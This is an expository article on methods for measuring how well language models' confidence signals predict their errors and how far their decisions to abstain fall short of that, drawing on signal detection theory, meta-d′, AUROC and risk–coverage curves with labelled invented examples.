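# Measuring the gap between what a language model knows about its own errors and its willingness to abstain

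## A model's signals of error and its decision to answer

A large language model writes by repeatedly computing a probability for each word or piece of a word (a "token") that could come next, then picking one according to those probabilities. If someone asks it who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it will usually produce a name, and the sentence will read just as smoothly if the name is wrong. But the model often provides other evidence about the answer. It may have given the name only a slightly higher probability than another name, or it may produce a different name on a second try. Researchers can use this evidence to predict, often well above chance, which answers are wrong.

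A model could in principle act on signs that its answer is wrong and decline to answer, but often it does not. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that current models tend to overestimate their competence and attempt queries they cannot solve. Measuring this gap means comparing the model's choice to answer or abstain with a confidence signal, a number that researchers take from the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Here, a model "knows" about its errors to the extent that some such number is generally lower on its wrong answers than on its right ones, which does not imply that the model is aware of its errors.

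### Confidence signals

The signal that takes the least computation is token-probability confidence. On a multiple-choice question with options numbered 1 to 4, the model computes a probability for each digit right after the word "Answer:", and the probability of the digit it picks serves as its confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measure confidence this way in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Confidence is harder to measure for free-text answers because the model spreads its probability over every way of phrasing the same fact. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that "Washington" competes with "George Washington, the first US president". A low probability may therefore reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than about which president is correct.

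Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is in its answer, which gives its stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues show the model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and have it choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not expose, but stated confidence tends to be too high.

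Another approach is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. Self-consistency counts how often the most common answer appears. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning, so that different phrasings of the same answer count as one, then measures how widely the samples are spread across the groups. Both methods multiply the compute needed for each question by the number of samples.

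Finally, researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, to estimate the likelihood of an error from the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing its output. A probe needs access to those activations, and the model may not use the information the probe finds when it answers.

The quality of these signals depends largely on whether the model has already produced an answer. Yang and colleagues tested several signals that need no extra training, using a 4-billion-parameter model. They used each signal to sort mathematics problems into those the model could solve (at least one of five attempts correct) and those it could not. They scored the sorting by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives both classes equal weight. Self-consistency over five answers reached 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75. The lowest token probability within a single answer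 did about as well, at 0.76. Signals that used only the question scored no higher than 0.57. A study that finds a weak signal may therefore have used a weak method of measuring it, so a conclusion that the model doesn't know depends on the method as well as the model.

### Abstention

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, but describes real behaviour as a spectrum. A model may say "I don't know" and stop, or say that it can't answer and then guess. The survey gives three grounds for abstaining: the question has no determinable answer, the model is unlikely to get it right, or answering would conflict with human values. The gap between self-knowledge and behaviour concerns the second ground. A model that declines to name next year's lottery numbers has recognised that a question is unanswerable, a property usually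 called answerability. This tells us little about whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones on ordinary trivia.

With multiple-choice tests, researchers can avoid having to classify hedged prose. They add an option that means "I abstain" and count how often the model chooses it. But a model can be biased against the option itself. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of exam questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell steeply. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose that option less often than it should have, and including worked examples in the prompt did not help. "None of the above" is a claim about the other options and not quite an abstention, but the result suggests that a model may avoid an option for reasons that have little to do with its confidence in the others.

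### Measures, and an invented example

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers.

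A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If half of a model's answers on a test are wrong, a signal that assigns 0.91 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration. A signal that assigns 0.5 to every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking, which no rescaling can improve if it keeps the answers in the same order. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model with further training on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, and that flattening all its probabilities by the same factor largely fixed this on three tests.

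Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Wen and colleagues describe coverage as a measure of the model's willingness to respond, which is a bit loose because coverage also falls when harder questions lower the model's confidence, even if the model is just as likely as before to answer at each level of confidence. In the stricter sense, willingness to abstain is how readily a model abstains at a given level of confidence.

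In an invented example, a model is asked 1,000 questions, 200 at each of five levels of confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and averages 50%, so it would get 500 right if it had to answer everything. When it is allowed to abstain, it answers most questions at every level, but fewer where its confidence is low.

| Confidence | Questions | Correct if all answered | Share answered | Answers given | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions |
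|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 70% | 140 | 14 | 126 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 80% | 160 | 48 | 112 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 95% | 190 | 133 | 57 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 100% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 87% | 870 | 465 | 405 | 130 |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

Coverage is 87%. Selective risk is 405 out of 870, or about 47%, against 50% if the model had answered everything. The abstentions lower the risk because the model would have got 95 of the 130 skipped questions wrong. But it also gave 140 answers at a confidence of 0.1, and 126 of them were wrong. The example assumes that accuracy at each confidence level is the same for answered and skipped questions, so the abstentions contain no information about errors beyond the confidence signal. This may not hold for real models. A model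 might skip exactly those questions at 0.5 that it would have got wrong, in which case its abstentions would contain information about its errors that the signal does not.

### The 2022 study of self-evaluation

Much of the later work builds on two signals that Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic defined and tested on models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The first, P(True), concerns a particular answer. The model proposes an answer, then receives a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and the options (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". The second, P(IK), for "I know", concerns the question alone.

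The largest models judged their own answers fairly well with P(True), at least when the prompt included a few worked examples. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Without examples, the values were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 0.5. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer code.

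P(IK) required training, so the researchers added an extra output to the model and sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions. A question with 20 right answers, for example, went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.864. The ability carried over only partly to other kinds of task. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained version reached 0.606, and its P(IK) values were almost uniformly low. Training on LAMBADA and other tasks as well as trivia raised the AUROC to 0.853.

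What P(IK) measures is also somewhat uncertain. A model could score well by learning which questions are hard for anybody, without learning anything specific to itself. To test this, the researchers compared two models of about equal ability that were trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, so general difficulty probably explains much of the signal.

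The models answered every question they were given. The researchers then set a cut-off of 0.5 and compared the answers above it with the rest. The study left open whether a model would have withheld the doubtful answers on its own.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists have long called the two sides of this split monitoring and control. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) describe human memory as having two levels, an object level that remembers and a meta-level that tracks how the remembering is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops an activity. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

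In Nelson and Narens's account, when a person tries to answer a question from memory, a quick feeling of knowing determines whether they search at all. If the search turns up a candidate answer, they compare their confidence in it with a threshold before saying it. That threshold can change even when memory doesn't. Nelson and Narens cite findings that marijuana makes people give more wrong answers without changing their chance of recalling the right one, and that high altitude, in a study at Mount Everest, made wrong answers less frequent, again with no change in correct recall. A count of wrong answers alone therefore can't distinguish worse judgement from a shifted threshold. Nelson and Narens chose their statistics to separate the two, and the same problem arises with language models.

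Several recent papers adopt the distinction between monitoring and control. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) separates systems that have accurate information about their errors but don't act on it from systems that control without monitoring, for instance by refusing a fixed share of questions regardless of what the questions are. It adapts a design by the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith, whose participants answered questions and then decided whether to volunteer or withhold each answer. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) borrows the sequence of judgements and queries the model after each attempt at a problem, on the principle that monitoring is useful only once something acts on it. Kumaran and colleagues split the process into forming confidence and applying a policy that compares it with a threshold. They present this as a description of what the system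 computes, not of how the network implements it.

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models and many loose uses of the word. It reports mixed evidence on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. It is more definite about predicting success and difficulty, where models sometimes have useful information but often don't act on it.

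### Why the cost of an error matters

Whether the model should have abstained on the 126 questions it got wrong in the table's first row depends on how wrong answers are scored. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn nothing, answering all 1,000 questions would earn 500 points. The model earned 465, so its abstentions lost it 35 points. Under this scoring, its only mistake was to abstain at all, even on questions where its confidence was 0.1.

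If each wrong answer now loses a point, answering everything scores zero, the model's actual behaviour scores 60, and answering only at confidence 0.7 and 0.9 would score 240. The model's confidence and behaviour are unchanged, but it now answers far too often. In general, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the answering threshold, which rises with the penalty for wrong answers.

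Most tests of language models do not penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the evaluations on popular leaderboards and finds that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several of the most cited benchmarks as all-or-nothing and concludes that the best strategy on them is never to abstain. Training can also encourage guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that guessing carries no penalty when developers train a model by rewarding only correct answers. They report that such training often worsens calibration and produces more wrong answers in other areas.

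A model that answers at a confidence of 0.1 might not be using its confidence to decide whether to answer, or it might be using it with a threshold near zero because its training rewarded that. These two cases are hard to tell apart in an experiment that doesn't state a penalty for wrong answers.

The choice of which questions to skip is less ambiguous. The model in the table abstained on 10 questions at a confidence of 0.7 but answered 140 at 0.1, and no single penalty for wrong answers would justify both choices. If it had answered those 10 and skipped 10 of the 140, its coverage would still be 87%, and it could expect six more correct answers and six fewer wrong ones.

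## How well confidence and answering decisions separate right from wrong

One way to measure the gap is to compare how well the confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the decision to answer or abstain does. If the model in the invented table answered every question, its 500 right and 500 wrong answers would form 250,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 188,000 of those pairs, and the two are equal in 34,000. Counting each tie as half gives 205,000 out of 250,000, an AUROC of 0.82.

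The same calculation works for the model's decision, scored as 1 for answering and 0 for abstaining. The model answers 465 of the 500 questions it would get right (93%) and 405 of the 500 it would get wrong (81%), a difference of 0.12. For a score with only two values, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half this difference, or 0.56.

A model that abstained at random would score 0.5, however often it abstained. A plain count of wrong answers, by contrast, depends on how often the model abstains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random lowers the share of questions answered wrongly without improving the model's decisions about when to answer.

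### The ceiling on a yes/no decision

Comparing the AUROC of 0.82 for confidence with 0.56 for decisions exaggerates the gap, because confidence has five levels in this example and a decision has only two. If the model answered whenever its confidence was 0.5 or higher, it would answer 84% of the questions it would get right and 36% of those it would get wrong, for an AUROC of 0.74. A cut-off of 0.7 also gives 0.74, and cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.9 give 0.66. No policy based on this confidence signal alone can beat 0.74, so the fair comparison is 0.74 against 0.56.

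Most of the gap between the model's 0.56 and the 0.74 that two policies reach comes from how rarely the model abstains. It answers 87% of the questions, while those policies answer 60% and 40%. If the model still answered 87% but skipped the 130 questions with the lowest confidence, it would reach only 0.60. Coverage is the same in that comparison, so the 0.04 difference between 0.56 and 0.60 comes from the model's poor choice of questions to skip.

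Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured both confidence and abstention in Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Each model first answered multiple-choice questions from a version of the factual benchmark SimpleQA and from MMLU-Pro, which has harder exam questions. Later it saw its own choice and decided whether to pass it on to a user or say "I don't know". Across the eight combinations of model and test, token-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. In every combination, the model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. Treated as a yes/no signal of error, the decision to abstain had an AUROC of about 0.51 to 0.61.

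The ceiling narrows this gap too. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width on right and wrong answers, a yes/no decision based on a signal with an AUROC of 0.62 can reach at most 0.59, and one based on a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 can reach at most 0.72. The choice of signal affects the gap more than the ceiling does. Stated confidence on a ten-class scale reached only 0.53 to 0.65 on the same answers, so a comparison based on it might have shown hardly any gap. Kumaran focuses on a different quantity, the decision–truth gap, which is how much better a signal predicts the later decision than it predicts correctness.

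### Sensitivity and criterion

The bell curves come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions such as whether a faint tone was present. Nelson and Narens wanted to distinguish poor judgement from a misplaced threshold, and the theory gives a separate measure of each.

Applied to abstention, the theory assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that its answer is right. These amounts form a bell curve over the questions it would get right, and a second bell curve of the same width, centred lower, over the questions it would get wrong. The sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The model answers when the evidence exceeds the criterion, c, which is measured from the midpoint between the two centres. A negative criterion means that the model answers readily, and a positive one means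 that it is cautious.

Researchers can estimate both numbers from the decisions alone. Let H be the share of questions the model answers among those it would get right, and F the share it answers among those it would get wrong. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

| Policy in the invented example | Coverage | H | F | Yes/no AUROC | d′ | c |
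|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at 0.3 and above | 80% | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.39 | −1.05 |
| Answer at 0.5 and above | 60% | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.35 | −0.32 |
| Answer at 0.7 and above | 40% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Answer at 0.9 and above | 20% | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| The model's own decisions | 87% | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | −1.18 |

The four policies that follow confidence have different yes/no AUROCs but almost the same d′, because moving the cut-off changes only the criterion. The model's own decisions have a d′ of 0.60, less than half that of the policies, so its low threshold only partly explains its behaviour. The model also follows its confidence loosely, and the yes/no AUROC mixes these two faults together.

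This clean separation depends on the two curves having the same width, which they roughly do in the invented figures but often don't in real models. Researchers can check this by plotting z(H) against z(F) at many cut-offs, since equal widths give a line with a slope of 1. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the confidence signal for four small open models. The slopes on trivia questions ranged from 0.78 for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 1.18 for Llama-3-8B-Base. Slopes that far from 1 make the equal-width formula for d′ give somewhat different values at different cut-offs.

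### Meta-d′

In psychology, d′ more often describes performance on the task itself. For a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, H is the share of positive sentences it calls positive, F is the share of negative sentences it calls positive, and d′ measures how well it tells the two kinds apart. A higher d′ tends to raise the AUROC of confidence. When the two kinds are far apart, most mistakes fall close to the criterion, where confidence should be low, while most right answers lie well away from it. A model can therefore look better at judging its answers just because the task is easier.

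Meta-d′ is meant to correct for this. Given a d′ and a criterion, the theory predicts how often an ideal observer would give each confidence rating after right and wrong answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ that best fits the ratings the model actually gave. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the confidence ratings use all the information available for the task. A lower ratio means some of that information was lost.

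In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) measured both numbers for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on 20,000 texts for the first task and 10,000 for each of the other two.

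| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
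| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The AUROC of confidence was strongly correlated with d′ (rank correlation 0.9). GPT-5's AUROC dropped from 0.87 on the first task to 0.73 on the second, but its ratio hardly changed, which suggests that the second task was harder and that GPT-5 was no worse at judging its own answers. AUROC and the ratio can also rank results differently. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

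The ratio describes how much information reaches the confidence ratings. It does not measure abstention, and a model with a perfect ratio could still answer every question. Servajean and Servajean's second experiment comes closer to measuring behaviour, although the models had to choose between two responses and could not abstain. The prompt described one of the responses as risky. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5's criterion was −0.13 without a warning and moved to −1.21 or 1.00, depending on which response carried the risk. In both cases, the model became more reluctant to give the risky response. The other two models mostly shifted in the same way, but less far, and Mistral did not respond to one of the warnings on that task. GPT-5's sensitivity also changed between some conditions, by as much as 41%, so the warning affected more than its criterion.

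A general instruction to be careful worked less well in Cacioli (2026), *LLMs as Signal Detectors*. Under a conservative system prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10.6% of trivia questions and Mistral-7B-Instruct refused 8.0%, but sensitivity fell and the criterion barely moved. The criterion here describes where the answers' confidence values lie, not a threshold the models used to abstain.

### Disputes about the ratio

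AUROC depends only on how confidence scores are ranked, so general overconfidence doesn't affect it. *The future of metacognition research*, a review, explains that task performance still does. The ratio's main addition is that it is meant to correct for task performance, though researchers disagree about how well it does so.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, found that no measure clearly outperformed the ratio, and that every measure without a correction for task performance depended strongly on that performance. But Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, showed that the ratio still depends on task performance to some extent. Its test–retest reliability was also quite poor at the numbers of trials that psychologists normally use. Researchers can easily collect many more trials from language models, which helps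 with the poor reliability but not with the dependence on task performance.

A more basic objection is that meta-d′ doesn't suit questions with free-text answers. The d′ in the denominator has to come from a choice between two responses, such as positive and negative, and a question about the capital of a country offers no such choice. Researchers can relabel the answers as correct and incorrect and run the calculation anyway, but Cacioli argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. The ratios Cacioli got this way ranked the models in nearly the same order as the slopes of their curves did (a correlation of 0.95), so they mostly measured unequal widths. Servajean and Servajean accept that relabelling may break the method's assumptions, but they recommend meta-d′ wherever it applies.

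Dividing by d′ can also make results unstable. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions, one with 16-bit numbers and one compressed to take less memory. Of four subjects, arts and literature had the highest ratio in the 16-bit version (1.54) and the lowest in the compressed version (0.61). The subjects' rankings by ratio had zero correlation between the two versions, while their rankings by AUROC were the same. Some of the d′ values were below 0.5, where small changes in d′ have a large effect on the ratio. The study also applied meta-d′ to free-text answers, which Cacioli has since stopped doing, so it is better evidence against that practice than against using the ratio in two-choice tasks.

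### Metacognitive information

In place of the ratio, Cacioli uses a measure from information theory that works for any kind of question:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before confidence is taken into account, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. In the invented example, confidence removes 26% of the uncertainty, the best yes/no policy would remove 18%, and the model's own decisions remove about 2%.

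Cacioli applied the measure to Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. On TriviaQA at the standard setting, confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty for the base Llama and 15% for Gemma. The other two models fell in between.

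The study then kept only the most confident half of each model's answers. This is abstention at 50% coverage, with the researcher choosing the cut-off. The base Llama's accuracy rose by 26 points, from 48% to 74%, and Gemma's rose by 17 points from 63%. The four models ranked in the same order by metacognitive information as by accuracy gained, a correlation of +1.00. An earlier version of the paper reported +0.80, before Cacioli corrected grading errors.

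Neither correlation is strong evidence. A random ordering of four models would match perfectly one time in 24. Both quantities also come from the same confidence values and grades, so one would almost expect a close match. The result confirms that a more informative signal is more useful for selecting answers, but the models did not select the answers themselves. Metacognitive information also ranked the models in the same order as AUROC, so the extra correction did not change the order here.

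### The mix of questions and the number of errors

The AUROC of confidence depends on which questions a test contains. If the invented test had only the 600 questions at confidence 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the AUROC of confidence would fall from 0.82 to 0.68, the ceiling for a yes/no decision from 0.74 to 0.63, and the AUROC of the model's decisions from 0.56 to 0.52. The gap between the model's decisions and the ceiling would shrink from 0.18 to 0.11, even though the model would be just as accurate and as willing to answer at each level of confidence. Comparing gaps across tests, or across models for which the same test is easier or harder, can therefore be misleading.

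Subject matter has a similar effect. Cacioli found that the share of uncertainty removed for Gemma ranged from 8% on science and technology to 28% on popular culture and entertainment. An average over all subjects therefore depends on how many questions come from each subject.

Strong models create a different problem because they make few errors. If a model gets 980 of 1,000 questions right, the AUROC rests on 20 wrong answers. If the confidence for one of these moves from below that of every right answer to above it, the AUROC drops by 0.05. d′ is also hard to estimate when the share H or F is close to 0 or 1, because z grows without limit in size there. Servajean and Servajean ran simulations to check how many trials they needed, and used 20,000 texts for the positive-or-negative task because d′ there was above 3. At that level of accuracy, 20,000 texts yield only about a thousand errors.

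### Coarse confidence scales

When a model states the same confidence for many answers, the ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If the model in the invented example reported only "high" for 0.5 and above and "low" for the rest, the AUROC of its stated confidence would be 0.74, the same as the highest AUROC a decision to answer or abstain could reach. The model would still have the five-level signal, but its stated confidence would reveal only part of it.

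Real models use scales this coarsely. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to report their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. In Kumaran's study, Gemma 4 31B gave 100 for more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, which made the scale useless there. In two of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings, which may partly explain why its AUROC was only 0.55 on the missing "the" while its ratio was 0.69.

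Dai and Wang also varied the confidence scale. A range of 0 to 20 gave a higher ratio of meta-d′ to d′ than 0 to 100 for all six models and a seventh added as a check. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama-4-Maverick. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 lowered the ratio by much more than the shorter range had raised it, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2. The models' reports clustered near the top of the new range.

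The advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain than its consistency suggests. Dai and Wang calculate d′ from confidence and correctness, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply to their ratio. They also count confidence above 90% or 95% of the scale's maximum as high. Only one whole number is above the 95% cutoff on a 0–20 scale, compared with five on a 0–100 scale, so changing the scale also changes which reports count as high. The finding that reports cluster on a few round numbers doesn't depend on these calculations.

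### Grading errors

A grader that marks right answers as wrong puts many confident answers in the group counted as wrong. If it did this to 30% of the right answers at every confidence level in the invented example, the AUROC of confidence would fall from 0.82 to 0.75, while the AUROC of the answering decisions would fall only from 0.56 to 0.55. The grader's errors would therefore narrow the gap between the two.

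In Cacioli's experiments, the automatic grader compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and often rejected right answers when the name appeared inside a longer sentence. A manual check in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found that it rejected 30.1% of right answers. A later check found that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, since some models write longer answers. This contradicted Cacioli's earlier argument that comparisons were still valid because the errors affected all conditions equally.

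Correcting the grading raised Mistral's measured accuracy on TriviaQA from 43% to 56% and moved it from first to third of the four models in metacognitive information. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* had presented Mistral as better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it is worse on the corrected grades. Under the original grading, more accurate models also seemed to have less informative confidence, and the two rankings were exact opposites. After the correction, the correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. The improved grader still makes errors, and about 18% of the answers it rejects are right.

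### Confidence in a different answer

The comparison assumes that the confidence, the grade and the decision concern the same answer. When a model abstains, there is no answer to grade, so researchers have to get one from another run in which the model must answer. That answer may differ from the one the model would have given in the run where it abstained. Kumaran's design avoids this problem by recording the answer first and showing it to the model again before the decision.

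Changing the model's settings causes a similar problem. Cacioli expected temperature to act like a shift in criterion, as rewards and penalties do in experiments on people. But a higher temperature can also change the model's answer, whereas the stimulus in those experiments stays the same. On the uncorrected grades, the base Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 59% at the lowest temperature to 34% at the highest, while the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Cacioli attributes the rise in AUROC to a wider spread of confidence values, not to any gain in knowledge.

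Training a model to abstain can also change its answers. TruthRL is a training method that gives a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and scores abstention as zero. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained this way with the original model, whose answers they withheld using a cut-off on an outside confidence signal. They set the cut-off so that both answered the same share of questions. Of the questions the trained model skipped, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. When semantic entropy was the outside signal, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 59.5% for a simple token-probability signal. The trained model also corrected more of the original model's answers than it spoiled, a net gain of about 5% of the questions it answered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its advantage over a good outside signal came mainly from better answers rather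 than better choices about when to abstain.

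## Risk–coverage curves and the model's own choice of questions

The yes/no AUROC depends on both how often a model abstains and how well it picks the questions to skip. Researchers can separate the two by comparing methods that answer the same share of questions. This approach comes from selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, credit C. K. Chow (1970) with formalizing the trade-off between errors and rejections. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) attributes the risk–coverage curve to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the framework to deep neural networks in 2017, using a method that leaves the trained network unchanged and accepts a prediction only if its confidence exceeds a threshold.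 Language researchers were slower to adopt the framework. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) compared methods on 17 datasets and concluded that the field still lacked one that worked well across tasks. Its simple baseline was the highest probability that the model gives to any class.

### Drawing the curve

To draw a risk–coverage curve, researchers have the model answer every question and sort the answers by confidence. They then work down the list, calculating at each position the coverage (the share of questions answered so far) and the selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). In the invented example from earlier, this gives the following points:

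| Answers kept | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 | 20% | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| 0.7 and above | 40% | 80 of 400 | 20% |
| 0.5 and above | 60% | 180 of 600 | 30% |
| 0.3 and above | 80% | 320 of 800 | 40% |
| 0.3 and above, plus 70 of the 200 at 0.1 | 87% | 383 of 870 | 44.0% |
| All answers | 100% | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| The model's own choices | 87% | 405 of 870 | 46.6% |

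*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

Coverage of 87% falls in the middle of a group of answers with equal confidence, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues choose at random. Here, a random 70 of the 200 answers at confidence 0.1 would include 63 wrong ones on average.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the curve's average height, so lower is better. It is about 0.265 in this example. If confidence were random, risk would be 50% at every coverage and the area would be 0.5. Even a perfect ranking would have an area of 0.153, because only 500 answers are right and any coverage above 50% includes wrong ones.

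### The model's position relative to the curve

The curve shows the risk an outside rule could achieve at each coverage by withholding the answers with the lowest confidence. A model that decides for itself which questions to skip has one coverage and one risk, so it appears as a single point. The height of that point above the curve is the added risk from skipping the wrong questions. In the example, the height is 2.5 percentage points, which means the rule would have given 22 fewer wrong answers and 22 more right ones at the same coverage. Skipping 130 questions at random would have left the risk at 50%. The rule lowers it by 6.0 points and the model by 3.4, so the model gets somewhat over half of the reduction the rule achieves.

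This small difference doesn't show whether 87% is too much coverage. A model that never abstained would lie exactly on the curve, at its right-hand end, even if most of its answers were wrong and it had very low confidence in them. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, using the rule would raise the model's score from 60 to 104 at 87% coverage and to 240 at 40% coverage.

A model can also have about the right coverage and still choose the wrong questions. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version, trained on a stronger model's written explanations, chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8% of them. But only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. If it had chosen the same share of problems at random, about 71% would have been correct.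 A version trained by reinforcement learning got 87.8% of its decisions right.

### Matched coverage

Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare abstention methods at matched coverage, meaning that each method answers the same share of the questions. They show why this matters with two models, one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers and the second far more right ones, but neither fact shows which is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

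Their solution is to take the coverage c that an abstaining model happens to have, set the cut-off on an outside confidence signal to give the same coverage, and compare the two risks. They then split the risk exactly:

risk at c = r₀/c − A − [(1 − c)/c] × D

r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of the starting model's wrong answers that the abstaining model corrected, as a share of the questions answered. D is the share of skipped questions that the starting model got wrong. An outside cut-off doesn't change any answers, so its A is zero.

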